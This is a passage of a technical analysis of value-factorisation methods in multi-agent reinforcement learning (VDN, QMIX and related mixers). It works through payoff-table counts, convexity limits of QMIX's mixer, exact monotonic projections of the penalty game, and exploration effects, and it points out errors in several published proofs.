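Kortvelesy and Prorok (2022), in *QGNN*, use slopes to reach the same conclusion about the matching game. They treat the two actions as the numbers 0 and 1 and fit a smooth function to the payoffs. Increasing agent 1's number lowers the team's payoff when the partner plays 0 and raises it when the partner plays 1. Agent 1's utility depends only on its own action, so it changes in the same direction in both cases. In one of them, the joint value must therefore fall as the utility rises. The ranking test gives the same result without a smooth function and works for any number of actions.

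Kortvelesy and Prorok add that monotonicity becomes possible if an agent's utility can depend on information from other agents, and their method, QGNN, lets agents exchange messages before choosing. In the matching game, though, each agent lacks its partner's current action, and messages about past observations don't reveal it unless the agent can predict what its partner will do. Kortvelesy and Prorok acknowledge that agents must infer each other's actions, which is easy when policies are identical and deterministic but not when they are random.

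Giving the mixer the true state doesn't help either. QMIX's hypernetworks can produce a different monotonic function in every state, but the reversals in the penalty and matching games occur between actions within a single state, where the mixer has one set of non-negative weights and each agent has one set of utilities.

### How many tables pass

Few possible payoff tables are monotonic. If two agents have k actions each and all k² payoffs are different, then whether the table is monotonic depends only on the order of the payoffs, and there are (k²)! possible orders.

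In a monotonic table, each agent has a strict ranking of its actions, so exactly one ordering of the rows and columns gives a sorted grid, in which payoffs increase to the right and downwards. Shuffling the rows and columns of a sorted grid produces k! × k! different monotonic tables, so we only need to count the sorted grids.

The hook-length formula, a standard result in combinatorics, counts the sorted grids. The hook length of a cell is 1 plus the number of cells to its right plus the number below it. For three actions, the hook lengths are 5, 4, 3 in the first row, 4, 3, 2 in the second and 3, 2, 1 in the third, and their product is 8,640. The number of sorted grids is 9! divided by this product, or 42. Multiplying by 3! × 3! gives 1,512 monotonic orders out of 362,880, or 1 in 240.

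| Actions per agent | Sorted grids | Monotonic orders | All orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,512 | 362,880 | 1 in 240 |
| 4 | 24,024 | 13,837,824 | 20,922,789,888,000 | 1 in 1,512,000 |

The first row can be checked directly. In one third of the possible orderings of the four payoffs in a two-by-two table, the two largest sit on a diagonal, and each agent's better action depends on what its partner does. In the other two thirds, the two largest share a row or column. One agent then has the same better action whatever its partner does, and the other agent does too in half of these cases. Neither agent's better action depends on its partner, therefore, in one third of all orderings.

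More agents also make monotonic tables rarer. With three agents and two actions each, there are eight payoffs, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Once each agent's better action is fixed, 48 of these orders are consistent with all the rankings. There are 2³ ways to fix the better actions, so 384 orders are monotonic, or 1 in 105.

All of these tables satisfy the individual-global-max condition, because a table with no equal payoffs has a single best joint action. So if every payoff order is weighted equally, far more tables satisfy the condition than a monotonic mixer can represent.

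Real tasks are not random tables, so this is no reason to expect QMIX to fail on almost all of them. An action such as moving out of an enemy's range is often good for much the same reason whatever the teammates do. Tao and colleagues argue that monotonic methods suit the StarCraft challenge because one agent's action in a single step has little effect on the overall result. A small effect can still change sign depending on what teammates do, but a mixer that cannot represent that change makes only a small error in the values.

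The count also doesn't measure how close the best monotonic fit comes to a given table. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on random tables with two to four agents and two to four actions each. The highest payoff was always 10, and the rest were drawn at random between 0 and 10. Very few of the larger tables could have been monotonic, yet QMIX's estimate of the highest payoff was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

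### A count of states instead of tables

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *ConcaveQ*, which proposes a non-monotonic mixer, offer a different count as evidence against monotonic ones. In their setting, each of n agents has its own local state, one of |S| possibilities, and |A| actions. A joint state consists of all the agents' local states together. They ask in how many joint states the greedy joint action agrees with the true best one. If the best actions are spread uniformly at random over the joint states, and n is at least log_|S|(2|A| log₂|A|) + 1, their theorem states that the expected share is at most

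((e + 1) / |A|) × δⁿ⁻¹

for some constant δ between 0 and 1. Here e is about 2.718, so the first factor is below 1 only with four or more actions. Li and colleagues conclude that monotonic factorisation can recover only an arbitrarily small share of the best joint actions as the number of agents or actions grows.

The theorem depends on each agent's utility using only that agent's local state. Suppose two agents have four actions each, and the best joint action is chosen at random for each joint state. Agent 1 must choose one action for each of its local states, although the best action changes with agent 2's local state. Its choice will be right about a quarter of the time, or slightly more if it picks the action that is most often best. Both agents will be right in about one joint state in sixteen.

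As in the hidden-bit game, a better mixer would not help. The same limit applies to ConcaveQ's agents, which also choose actions based on their own histories during execution. With full observation, the limit would disappear even for a monotonic mixer. The theorem therefore measures the loss caused by missing information rather than how many payoff tables a monotonic mixer can represent.

The published proof also mistakenly sets δ to the smallest of the agents' conditional probabilities of choosing correctly, when an upper bound on their product needs the largest. The argument still works with the largest, provided it stays below 1. The assumption that best actions are random is a bigger concern, for the same reason as with random tables.

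### Sums, monotonic mixers and IGM-complete mixers

Monotonic mixers can represent more joint values than VDN's sums but fewer than IGM-complete mixers, which can represent every joint value that satisfies the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. Three small tables show how the three classes differ.

| Payoffs for (A, A), (A, B), (B, A), (B, B) | Sum | Monotonic mixer | IGM-complete mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
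| 0, 1, 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 8 | no | yes | yes |
| 8, −12, −12, 0 | no | no | yes |

A sum can reproduce a two-by-two table only if the two diagonals have the same total. In the first table, 0 + 2 equals 1 + 1. In the second, 0 + 8 does not equal 1 + 1, so a sum cannot reproduce it. The table is still monotonic, because B is better than A for each agent whatever the other does. The third table, the penalty game without action C, is not monotonic because it contains a reversal. It has a single best joint action, though, so utilities that favour A satisfy the individual-global-max condition.

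Ties complicate the last step of the sequence. If the team earns 1 when at least one of two agents acts and 0 otherwise, three joint actions tie for best, and they do not form a product set. This table is monotonic and satisfies the inclusion version of the condition, but not the equality version. IGM-complete mixers can therefore represent every monotonic table under the inclusion version, but the equality version excludes a few that have ties.

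The two-step game described earlier shows how the choice of class affects training, since one of its two branches uses the second table as its payoffs. VDN's learned values for that branch were −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. These are inaccurate, but the two diagonals have the same total, 4.64, because VDN's joint value is a sum of per-agent values. QMIX fitted all four payoffs, so at the first step it valued the branch at 7.92, which is 0.99 × 8, and the alternative at 6.93, which is 0.99 × 7.

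Rashid and colleagues also trained intermediate versions of the two methods on this game. The results follow the classes exactly:

| Method | How it combines utilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sum | 7 |
| VDN-S | Sum plus a number that depends on the state | 7 |
| QMIX-Lin | Weighted sum, with weights that depend on the state | 7 |
| QMIX-NS | Nonlinear mixer, with weights that do not depend on the state | 8 |
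| QMIX | Nonlinear mixer, with weights that depend on the state | 8 |

VDN-S and QMIX-Lin use the state, but within any one state they add up one term per agent, so they cannot represent the joint values 0, 1, 1, 8. QMIX-NS can, even though its weights are the same in every state. The nonlinearity is therefore what mattered in this game. Missing information and uneven exploration cannot explain the difference, because the agents saw the full state and explored completely at random.

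### QMIX's own mixer is narrower still

QMIX's mixer has one hidden layer of ELU units and non-negative weights. It cannot approximate every monotonic function arbitrarily closely, however wide that layer is, although Rashid and colleagues state that it can if the layer is wide enough.

The slope of the ELU function never decreases. It grows from near 0 towards 1 for negative inputs and stays at 1 for positive ones, which makes the function convex. Now take one hidden unit and two agents, each with a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring action. Switching agent 1 to its higher-scoring action increases the unit's input by some amount d₁ ≥ 0, and switching agent 2 increases it by d₂ ≥ 0. If the input starts at s, convexity gives

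ELU(s + d₁ + d₂) − ELU(s + d₂) ≥ ELU(s + d₁) − ELU(s).

In other words, agent 1's switch adds at least as much after agent 2 has switched as it did before. The mixer's output is a sum of such units with non-negative weights, plus a constant, so the same inequality holds for the whole mixer. With 1 for each agent's higher-scoring action and 0 for its lower-scoring one,

f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) ≥ f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

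No choice of utilities can avoid this, because the argument depends only on their order. A wider layer does not help, because the inequality holds for each unit separately. The hypernetworks do not help either, because the weights they produce are non-negative in every state.

The inequality holds because each unit in QMIX's mixer applies a convex function to a sum with non-negative weights. Convexity of the mixer as a whole would not be enough, since max(x, y) is convex and monotonic but its values at the four points are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which violate the inequality. QMIX's mixer therefore cannot represent every convex monotonic function.

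Those four values are also the payoffs when the team earns 1 if either agent acts. The table is monotonic, but 1 + 0 is less than 1 + 1, so QMIX cannot reproduce it. The closest fit, with all four joint actions equally common in training, is:

| | Wait | Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Act** | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The true table falls short of the inequality by 1. The smallest correction splits this shortfall equally among the four cells, adding 0.25 on one diagonal and subtracting 0.25 on the other, for a total squared error of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one agent instead scored waiting above acting, the inequality would no longer be a problem, but the mixer could not represent the benefit to the team when that agent acts, and the smallest possible error would double to 0.5.

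Each value in the fitted table is the sum of 0.25 and 0.5 for each agent that acts. VDN would learn exactly the same values, so the nonlinear mixer has no advantage here. Both agents still correctly choose to act, but the learned value of that joint action is 1.25 instead of 1. Suppose that, one step earlier, the team can enter this game or take a guaranteed 1.1. With γ = 0.99, the bootstrapped target for entering is about 1.24, so the team enters and gives up the better option.

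Such payoffs arise whenever agents can substitute for one another. In StarCraft, for example, Rashid and colleagues describe the need to avoid "overkill", or doing more damage to an enemy than is needed to destroy it. If either of two marines could finish off the same enemy, a second shot adds nothing. The inequality instead requires one agent's good action to be at least as valuable when the other agent's action is also good as when it is not.

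If the payoffs in a two-by-two table are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, half of the monotonic tables satisfy the inequality, because subtracting every payoff from 1 turns a monotonic table that satisfies it into one that doesn't, and vice versa. QMIX's mixer can fit the monotonic tables that satisfy it as closely as desired, so it covers about one random table in six, compared with one in three for monotonic mixers in general. The two-step game's payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8 easily satisfy the inequality, so the game could not reveal this limit.

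### Why the general result does not apply

Rashid and colleagues cite *Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Dugas, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) for their claim. But that paper deals with functions that are non-decreasing in two arguments and also convex in one of them, which suited its application to pricing call options. Its result is for a special class of network-like functions that it proposes, so it does not carry over to an ordinary layer of ELU units.

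Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) point out in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that networks with sign-constrained weights can approximate only convex functions when they use popular activations that keep growing instead of levelling off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that adding more layers of the same type does not help, because applying one convex, non-decreasing function to another always produces a third.

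Both offer ways round the limit. Runje and Shankaranarayana combine the original activation σ(x) with two others derived from it. One is bounded, and the other is the point reflection −σ(−x), which is concave if σ is convex. A reflected unit can represent the either-agent-acts table. With utilities of 0 for waiting and 1 for acting, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂) equals 0 if both agents wait and 1 otherwise, and it never falls when a utility rises.

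Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotonic function on any finite set of points, provided the activations in successive layers level off on opposite sides. For example, ELU levels off on the left and its reflection on the right. A payoff table has finitely many joint actions, so such a mixer could fit every monotonic table as closely as desired. They also prove that a network of at least four layers with ReLU activations and non-positive weights can approximate any monotonic function, because the negative signs reverse the curve from one layer to the next, which has the same effect as alternating the activations.

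Rashid and colleagues replaced ELU with tanh, though for a different reason. Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so its units need not obey the inequality. The mixer learned more strongly curved functions, especially in a battle with eight agents on each side, but the only benefit they saw was perhaps slightly faster learning in some runs. With ELU, the learned mixers were already close to linear at most time steps. On those maps, the convexity limit does not seem to have hurt QMIX's performance.

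## How the best monotonic fit can choose the wrong joint action

Errors in a monotonic mixer's values need not lead the agents to choose the wrong joint action. In the earlier table with payoffs of 10 and 9 for A, where only the two poor rows conflict, the closest monotonic fit has a total squared error of 2/3 but still gives (A, A) its exact value of 10. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) also note in *MAVEN* that QMIX's policy is not necessarily suboptimal just because QMIX cannot represent the optimal values.

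For the agents to choose badly, one of two other things has to go wrong. The closest monotonic table may have its maximum at the wrong joint action, so the agents would choose badly even after perfect training. Or the closest table may have its maximum in the right place, but training stops at a worse table. A different random start might fix the second problem, but the first needs a different mixer or a loss that weights joint actions unequally. In the much-cited penalty game, the arithmetic shows that the failure comes from training, although it is usually attributed to a misplaced maximum.

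### The idealised projection

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid and colleagues define an idealised QMIX that has no neural networks. Every agent sees the full state, the utilities are entries in a table, and the mixer can be any monotonic function. Each iteration first computes the bootstrapped target Q(s, a) for every joint action in every state. It then replaces the targets with the closest monotonic table:

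ΠQ = the monotonic table q that minimises Σₐ (Q(s, a) − q(s, a))².

This second step is the projection. It weights all joint actions equally and finds the exact minimum, so a bad result cannot come from uneven exploration, too little training or too small a network. In a one-step game with fixed payoffs, projecting the payoff table once gives the final answer. QMIX in practice differs in all these respects. In particular, its replay buffer weights each joint action by how often the agents took it.

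Tao and colleagues describe a way to find the projection for a small table. The method fixes a ranking of each agent's actions and finds the closest table that respects those rankings. It repeats this for every combination of rankings and keeps the table with the smallest error. For fixed rankings, finding the closest table is a standard least-squares problem called isotonic regression. The solution keeps payoffs that already respect the rankings and replaces conflicting payoffs with a shared average.

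In the matching game, suppose both agents rank A above B. The joint action (A, A) can keep its value of 1. But the value of (B, B) may not exceed that of (A, B) or (B, A), although its payoff is 1 and theirs is 0. The three cells therefore share an average of 1/3, and the squared error is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 2/3. The other three pairs of rankings give the same error:

| Top-ranked actions of agents 1 and 2 | (A, A) | (A, B) | (B, A) | (B, B) | Actual payoff |
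|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B and A | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Rashid and colleagues print the first two fits and say they are the only two possible. The last two are equally close but lead to the wrong joint action. In the third row, for example, agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, so the team earns 0 although the fitted value is 2/3.

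The idealised algorithm picks at random among equally good fits. If each of the four is equally likely, the agents fail to match half the time. Rashid and colleagues used the example to show that the QMIX operator is not a contraction. A contraction always brings two tables closer together and therefore has a single fixed point. Two equally good fits are enough to show that the operator is not a contraction, so their conclusion stands.

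They also prove that if the projection has the right maximum, it gives that maximum its exact value. The argument works when "the maximum" means the greedy joint action. Suppose the greedy joint action is truly best but its fitted value is too low. Raising that one value to the true payoff reduces the error, and the table stays monotonic because each agent already ranks its part of the joint action first. If the fitted value is too high, capping every value in the table at the true maximum corrects it. The cap preserves the rankings and makes no cell less accurate, since no payoff exceeds it. In both cases a closer monotonic table exists, so the original was not the closest.

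The condition is needed because of ties. In the last two fits of the matching game, (A, A) shares the highest fitted value and is truly a best joint action, but its fitted value is 2/3 instead of the true 1. Raising only that value to 1 would create a reversal, because one of the agents ranks A below B. The proof by Rashid and colleagues covers any joint action that attains the fitted maximum, so it doesn't account for this case.

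### What VDN and QMIX learned in the penalty game

In their fully random training runs on the penalty game, Son and colleagues drew batches of 32 samples, and their QMIX mixer had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. It learned these joint values:

| QMIX's learned values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
| **B** | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **C** | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

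Agent 1's utility was highest for B and agent 2's was highest for C, so the team earned 0 instead of 8. VDN's agents also earned 0.

For VDN, the best fit itself is at fault. Against a partner choosing at random, A has an average payoff of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each average −4. The overall average is −4.44. The same formula as for the two-step game then gives the best additive fit:

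- both agents choose A: −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22
- exactly one chooses A: −5.33 − 4 + 4.44 = −4.89
- neither chooses A: −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56

The best additive fit therefore ranks the optimal joint action last. Its total squared error is 455.1. The values VDN learned came very close to this fit, with an error of 457.7, so more training would not have helped.

The exact projection of the game has the correct maximum, contrary to two published explanations of QMIX's similar failure. Son and colleagues attribute the failure to the monotonicity constraint. Rashid and colleagues agree, citing the game as one where the projection has the wrong maximum.

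### The exact projection of the penalty game

B and C have identical payoffs, so only A's place in each agent's ranking matters.

Suppose both agents rank A first. The value of (A, A) can then be exactly 8. For the remaining cells, choosing A must be at least as good as choosing B or C whatever the partner does. But when the partner chooses B or C, A has a payoff of −12 and the alternatives have 0. These conflicts link all eight remaining cells, four with a payoff of −12 and four with 0, so they share an average of −6:

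| Both rank A first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −6 | −6 |
| **B** | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| **C** | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Each of the eight cells is off by 6, so the squared error is 8 × 36 = 288. The greedy joint action is (A, A), which earns 8.

If both agents rank A last, (A, A) may not have a higher value than a cell where only one agent chooses A. The 8 and the four −12s share an average of (8 − 48)/5 = −8, and the four zeros stay exact:

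| Both rank A last | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| **B** | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The squared error is 16² + 4 × 4² = 320, and the agents earn 0.

The same averaging also gives the best fit for each of the other pairs of rankings. For instance, if agent 1 ranks A first and agent 2 ranks it last, the two cells where only agent 2 chooses A keep their value of −12, and the other seven each take their average, −2.29.

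| How the agents rank A | Smallest squared error | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both first | 288 | 8 |
| One first, one last | 315.4 | −12 |
| Both last | 320 | 0 |
| One in the middle, one last | 365.3 | 0 |
| One first, one in the middle | 376.8 | −12 |
| Both in the middle | 396.8 | 0 |

The closest monotonic table therefore has 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else. An idealised QMIX would choose (A, A) and value it correctly.

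Rashid and colleagues print a different table as the projection, with −12 in the five cells involving A and 0 in the other four. This table isn't the closest fit, even among those with the same ranking. Its only error is 20, at (A, A), which gives a squared error of 400. They argue that raising the value of (A, A) above −12 would increase the total squared error, because it would mean misjudging several other joint actions. But raising all five cells from −12 to −8 reduces the squared error at (A, A) to 256 and adds only 64 across the other four cells involving A, for a total of 320.

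Their general claim that the projection can have the wrong maximum is still correct, but the penalty game is not an example of it. *QR-MIX* (2020) states that VDN and QMIX cannot learn the optimal action in a version of the game whose best payoff is 12 instead of 8. This version supports the claim even less, because raising the best payoff increases the correct fit's advantage. The error stays at 288 when both agents rank A first, because that fit matches the payoff for (A, A) exactly, but it rises from 320 to 460.8 when both rank A last.

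### Why training can stop at a worse fit

The values QMIX learned in Son and colleagues' experiment have a squared error of 320.03. They almost exactly match the best table in which both agents rank A last, but that ranking is wrong. The small difference between the learned −8.08 and the table's −8 could have arisen because (A, A) made up 19.6% of the samples from the five cells involving A, instead of the expected 20%.

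The mixer was capable of the better fit. One ReLU unit is enough. If both agents have a utility of 14 for A and 0 for B and C, then

Qtot = max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 14) − 6

equals 8 when both choose A and −6 otherwise. The limit on QMIX's mixer described in the previous section therefore does not explain this failure.

A likely explanation starts with the average payoffs that also lead VDN to the wrong action. Early in training, before the mixer has learned how the two utilities interact, its output may be close to a weighted sum of them. Since A has a lower average payoff than B or C against a randomly acting partner, the gradients push its utility below theirs. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid the action needed for the best joint outcome because its average payoff is low.

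Once both agents rank A last, gradient descent cannot easily reverse that ranking. Small changes to the utilities leave the ranking unchanged, and no table with that ranking has an error below 320. For an agent's ranking to change, A's utility must first equal that of another action. The mixer then receives the same input for both actions, so it must give them the same values.

To calculate the size of this barrier, suppose agent 1's utility for A rises to equal its utility for B, while C remains higher and agent 2 still ranks A last. In the closest table, the six cells in rows A and B and the cell (C, A) all take their average value, −40/7 (about −5.71), while (C, B) and (C, C) keep their exact value of 0. The nine squared payoffs sum to 640, so the error is 640 − 7 × (40/7)² = 411.4. By symmetry, the error is the same if A ties with C instead, or if agent 2's ranking changes first. The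 error must therefore rise from 320 to at least 411.4 before the agents can reach a better ranking.

Gradient descent with small steps on the full loss would not cross that barrier. Training on random batches adds noise that could in principle get it across, but in this experiment it did not. Son and colleagues report only the final values, so the route that training took is inferred. Their results also don't show how often other random starting weights would lead to the correct fit.

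### When the best fit really is wrong

A small change to the penalty game makes the exact projection put its maximum at the wrong joint action. Let p be the payoff when both agents choose A. If both agents rank A first, the error is 288 for any p ≥ −6. If both rank A last, the error is (4/5)(p + 12)². The two errors are equal at p = √360 − 12, or about 6.97, and below that the projection ranks A last. With p = 6, the error is 288 for ranking A first and 259.2 for ranking it last, so perfectly trained agents would earn 0 instead of 6.

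Adding more actions has the same effect, even if they are copies of B and C. Suppose each agent has k actions and the payoff is again 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does and 0 otherwise. If both rank A first, the 2(k − 1) cells with a payoff of −12 and the (k − 1)² cells with a payoff of 0 must share one average, which gives an error of 288(k − 1)²/(k + 1). If both rank A last, only the 2k − 1 cells involving A share an average, and the error is 800(k − 1)/(2k − 1).

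| Actions per agent | Error if both rank A first | Error if both rank A last | Team's payoff under the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 266.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 288 | 320 | 8 |
| 4 | 518.4 | 342.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,120.7 | 378.9 | 0 |

The projection is right with two or three actions but wrong by a wide margin with four, where the best payoff would have to rise from 8 to about 12.6 to make it right again. Ranking A first distorts the value of every joint action that avoids A, and the number of these grows with the square of the number of alternatives. But the error from ranking A last can never exceed 400, because the mixer could set all the cells involving A to −12 and leave the rest exact.

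Better alternatives can also tip the balance. Tao and colleagues keep three actions but change the payoff for (B, B) from 0 to 3 and for (C, C) from 0 to 5. The best fit with both agents ranking A first still gives (A, A) its value of 8, but all the other cells become −5. Its mean squared error per cell is 45.56. The overall best fit has an error of 36.22:

| Best fit with payoffs of 3 and 5 added | A | B | C |
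|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| **B** | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | −8 | 1 | 5 |

Here the agents choose (C, C) and earn 5 instead of 8. Rashid and colleagues' general claim holds in this game, and better optimisation would not change the result.

A misplaced maximum doesn't require negative payoffs either. Mahajan and colleagues use this game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
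| **B** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Action C guarantees 10 whatever the partner does, while A risks earning 0 for the chance of an extra 0.4. If a monotonic fit ranks A first for both agents, it must value A at least as highly as B or C when the partner chooses B, although A's true payoff there is 0 and theirs is 10. The closest such fit assigns the five affected cells their average payoff of 6, for a squared error of 120.

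The best fit, with an error of 66.8, has both agents rank C first, A second and B third. It gives (A, A) and (C, C) the same value, 10.1, but C has the higher utility because it is worth much more than A when the partner chooses B, so the agents choose (C, C) and earn 10.

Mahajan and colleagues trained QMIX on this game with all joint actions equally common, and its agents chose the same joint action as they would under the best monotonic fit. Its learned values were much less accurate than that fit, with a total squared error of 115.6. It valued (C, C) at 11.87, more than any payoff in the table. The values look almost exactly like a sum of utilities, and their error is close to that of the best additive fit, 114.7. At least part of the gap between QMIX and the best monotonic fit comes from the mixer's limits rather than from training, since that fit violates the inequality that a one-layer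 QMIX mixer must satisfy.

The loss here is small, but it can be larger. Mahajan and colleagues prove a general result that implies QMIX still makes the wrong choice in this game if the 10.4 rises to 15. The exact fits show that the wrong choice persists up to about 18.4. For a best payoff p above 10, the fit that ranks C first has an error of 66.7 + 0.75(p − 10)², which reaches 120 only at that point, so the agents receive 10 instead of p until then.

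### Random payoff tables

These games were designed to cause errors, so they don't show how often QMIX chooses the wrong joint action. Son and colleagues also trained VDN and QMIX on the 310 random games in which QTRAN always found the best joint action.

| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| All three methods equal | 114 |
| QTRAN better, VDN and QMIX equal | 177 |
| QMIX better than VDN | 14 |
| VDN better than QMIX | 5 |

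QMIX therefore found the best joint action in between 114 and 128 games, or about 40%. Only about 1 random table in 240 is monotonic, so one or two of the 310 should be. QMIX must therefore have chosen correctly in over a hundred games whose payoffs it could not represent.

Failures were still more common than successes, and the counts do not show how many came from each of the two causes. For some of the tables, the best fit probably has its maximum at the wrong joint action, while for others training may have settled on a worse fit, as in the penalty game. Either cause could explain the five games in which VDN did better than QMIX. The best monotonic fit is always at least as close to the payoffs as the best additive one, but both methods minimise the error over the whole table, so a closer fit can still have its maximum at a worse joint action.

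More recent work also tends to treat wrong values as enough to show that a method fails. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) compares learned value tables with the true payoffs in two matrix games. QTRAN and the paper's own unconstrained method reproduced the payoffs accurately, while QMIX and QPLEX did not, especially in the non-monotonic game. The paper presents this as strong support for removing monotonicity constraints. QMIX's errors in a non-monotonic table are unavoidable and do not show whether the agents chose badly. QPLEX's errors, as in the XOR game, may come from training or network size rather than the constraint.

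## How exploration and weighting decide which joint action is learned

The fits in the previous section counted every joint action equally, whereas QMIX's replay buffer weights each one by how often the agents took it. If d(a) is the share of joint action a in the buffer, training looks for the monotonic table q that minimises

Σₐ d(a) (Q(a) − q(a))².

The fit therefore depends on the exploration strategy, as Rashid and colleagues point out. Suppose both agents prefer B in the penalty game and explore with ε = 0.05. Each plays A with probability 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so both play A, the best joint action, about once in 3,600 games. A buffer of 5,000 games would contain it once or twice. The agents' current preferences therefore affect the data from which they learn their next preferences.

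### Relative overgeneralisation

In the penalty game, relative overgeneralisation leads agents to avoid A because its average payoff is low. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term to a 2006 study of coordination games, where agents that learn separately receive penalties for each other's mistakes. When agents share a value function, the same problem arises from how the mixer divides credit between them.

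An additive learner such as VDN shows the effect most simply. If the agents explore independently, the best-fitting sum sets the difference between an agent's utilities for two actions to their average difference in payoff. Suppose the partner plays A with probability p in the penalty game. The average payoffs are

- for A: 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12
- for B: −12p

A is better only if 32p > 12, so the partner must play A more than 37.5% of the time. Under uniform exploration, it plays A only 33.3% of the time.

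With epsilon-greedy exploration, the agents tend to keep whichever action they both come to prefer first. If both prefer A, each plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3. This exceeds the threshold of 0.375 as long as ε is below 0.9375, so they keep preferring A under almost any amount of exploration. If both prefer B, each plays A with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3 and so below the threshold, and they never switch to A.

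Suppose agent 1 prefers A, agent 2 prefers B, and ε is small. Agent 1 mostly encounters agent 2 playing B, so it should switch to B, and agent 2 should switch to A for the same reason. If both agents' utilities were refitted completely each time, the agents would keep swapping preferences indefinitely. Real training changes utilities gradually, so one agent is likely to switch first, after which both prefer the same action.

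Wan and colleagues derived the additive fit for any two-agent table under epsilon-greedy exploration. The formula is the same as for uniform exploration, except that each average weights actions by how often the agents play them. They checked it on a version of the penalty game in which both agents choosing C earns 6. With ε = 0.2, the fit can settle with both agents preferring A or both preferring C. When both prefer C, the formula gives (A, A), whose true payoff is 8, a value of −24.38, and trained agents learned −24.34.

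In that game, training can settle on (A, A) only while the exploration rate ε is below 6/7, or about 0.857. Wan and colleagues report the same threshold in their experiments, and above it only the worse outcome remained. At ε = 0.4, about 35% of their training runs ended at the best joint action and 65% at the worse one.

They also state that monotonic mixers learn the same values as sums. Their derivation covers only weighted sums of utilities, though, and a nonlinear mixer behaves differently. Repeating the earlier calculation for the penalty game with epsilon-greedy frequencies in place of equal ones gives these thresholds:

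| Mixer | If both agents prefer A | If neither agent prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A survives if ε < 0.9375 | A never takes over |
| Any monotonic mixer, fitted exactly | A survives at every ε | A takes over if ε > 0.947 |

An exact monotonic fit can therefore escape the bad outcome, but only when exploration is almost entirely random. With less exploration, a wrong value for (A, A) adds little to the fitting error because the agents rarely play it. Ranking A first would add more error, because it would require wrong values for the much more common games in which only one agent tries A.

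Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a predator-prey task, where agents must catch prey together and are penalised for trying alone. With a penalty of −2, QMIX failed on the usual exploration schedule but learned to catch prey when ε fell more slowly or stayed at 1. With a penalty of −5, it failed on every schedule. In a payoff table with two agents, six actions and a penalty of −5, the exact fit under uniform exploration would still favour catching the prey, because the error is 178.6 for catching it and 204.5 for avoiding it. The limits of a monotonic table therefore don't fully explain the failure at −5, which could come from training or from the larger number of agents.

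### MAVEN's theorems on exploration

Mahajan and colleagues proved two results about when QMIX fails to learn the best joint action. Both concern tables like the earlier one with payoffs of 10.4, 10 and 0. The payoff is R + δ for one joint action, 0 for N₀ neighbouring ones, and R for the remaining N_R. Every agent has at least three actions.

Their first theorem assumes that all joint actions are equally common. QMIX then settles for R, however long it trains, if

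0 < δ ≤ R (√(N_R (N₀ + 1) / (N_R + N₀)) − 1).

With two agents and three actions, N₀ = 2 and N_R = 6, so the bound is R/2. For R = 10, this gives the best payoff of 15 mentioned earlier.

The proof compares two monotonic fits, one with its maximum at the best joint action and one with its maximum at a payoff of R. It considers only fits with one value for each kind of payoff, on the grounds that symmetry makes others unnecessary, but closer fits exist. In the game with 10.4, the proof's two fits have errors of 150 and 72.1, while the exact fits have errors of 120 and 66.8. The conclusion still holds for two agents and three actions, where the exact fits have their maximum at the wrong joint action over an even wider range.

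The second theorem covers epsilon-greedy exploration. If ε has fallen to v after T steps, and n agents have k actions each, it gives QMIX a probability of failure of at least

1 − exp(−Tv²/2) − (kⁿ − 1) exp(−Tv² / (2(kⁿ − 1)²))

for a stated range of δ. This bound rises with v, and Mahajan and colleagues conclude that more exploration lowers the chance of learning the best joint action. That doesn't follow, because a higher lower bound on failure need not mean more failure. With two agents, three actions and 100,000 steps, the bound is below zero at v = 0.05 and about 0.997 at v = 0.1. Most of this jump occurs because larger samples of exploratory actions have more predictable frequencies. Rashid and colleagues later described the result the other way round, as a lower bound on the chance of success that rises with ε.

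The range of δ is also too wide, because the algebra drops a factor of 1/(N_R + N₀) inside the square root. For R = 10 and v = 0.05, the printed range includes a best payoff of 20. But if the agents try the joint action with that payoff 95% of the time and the others equally often, an exact monotonic fit has its maximum at that action. With the factor restored, the range is empty for two agents and three actions, whatever v is.

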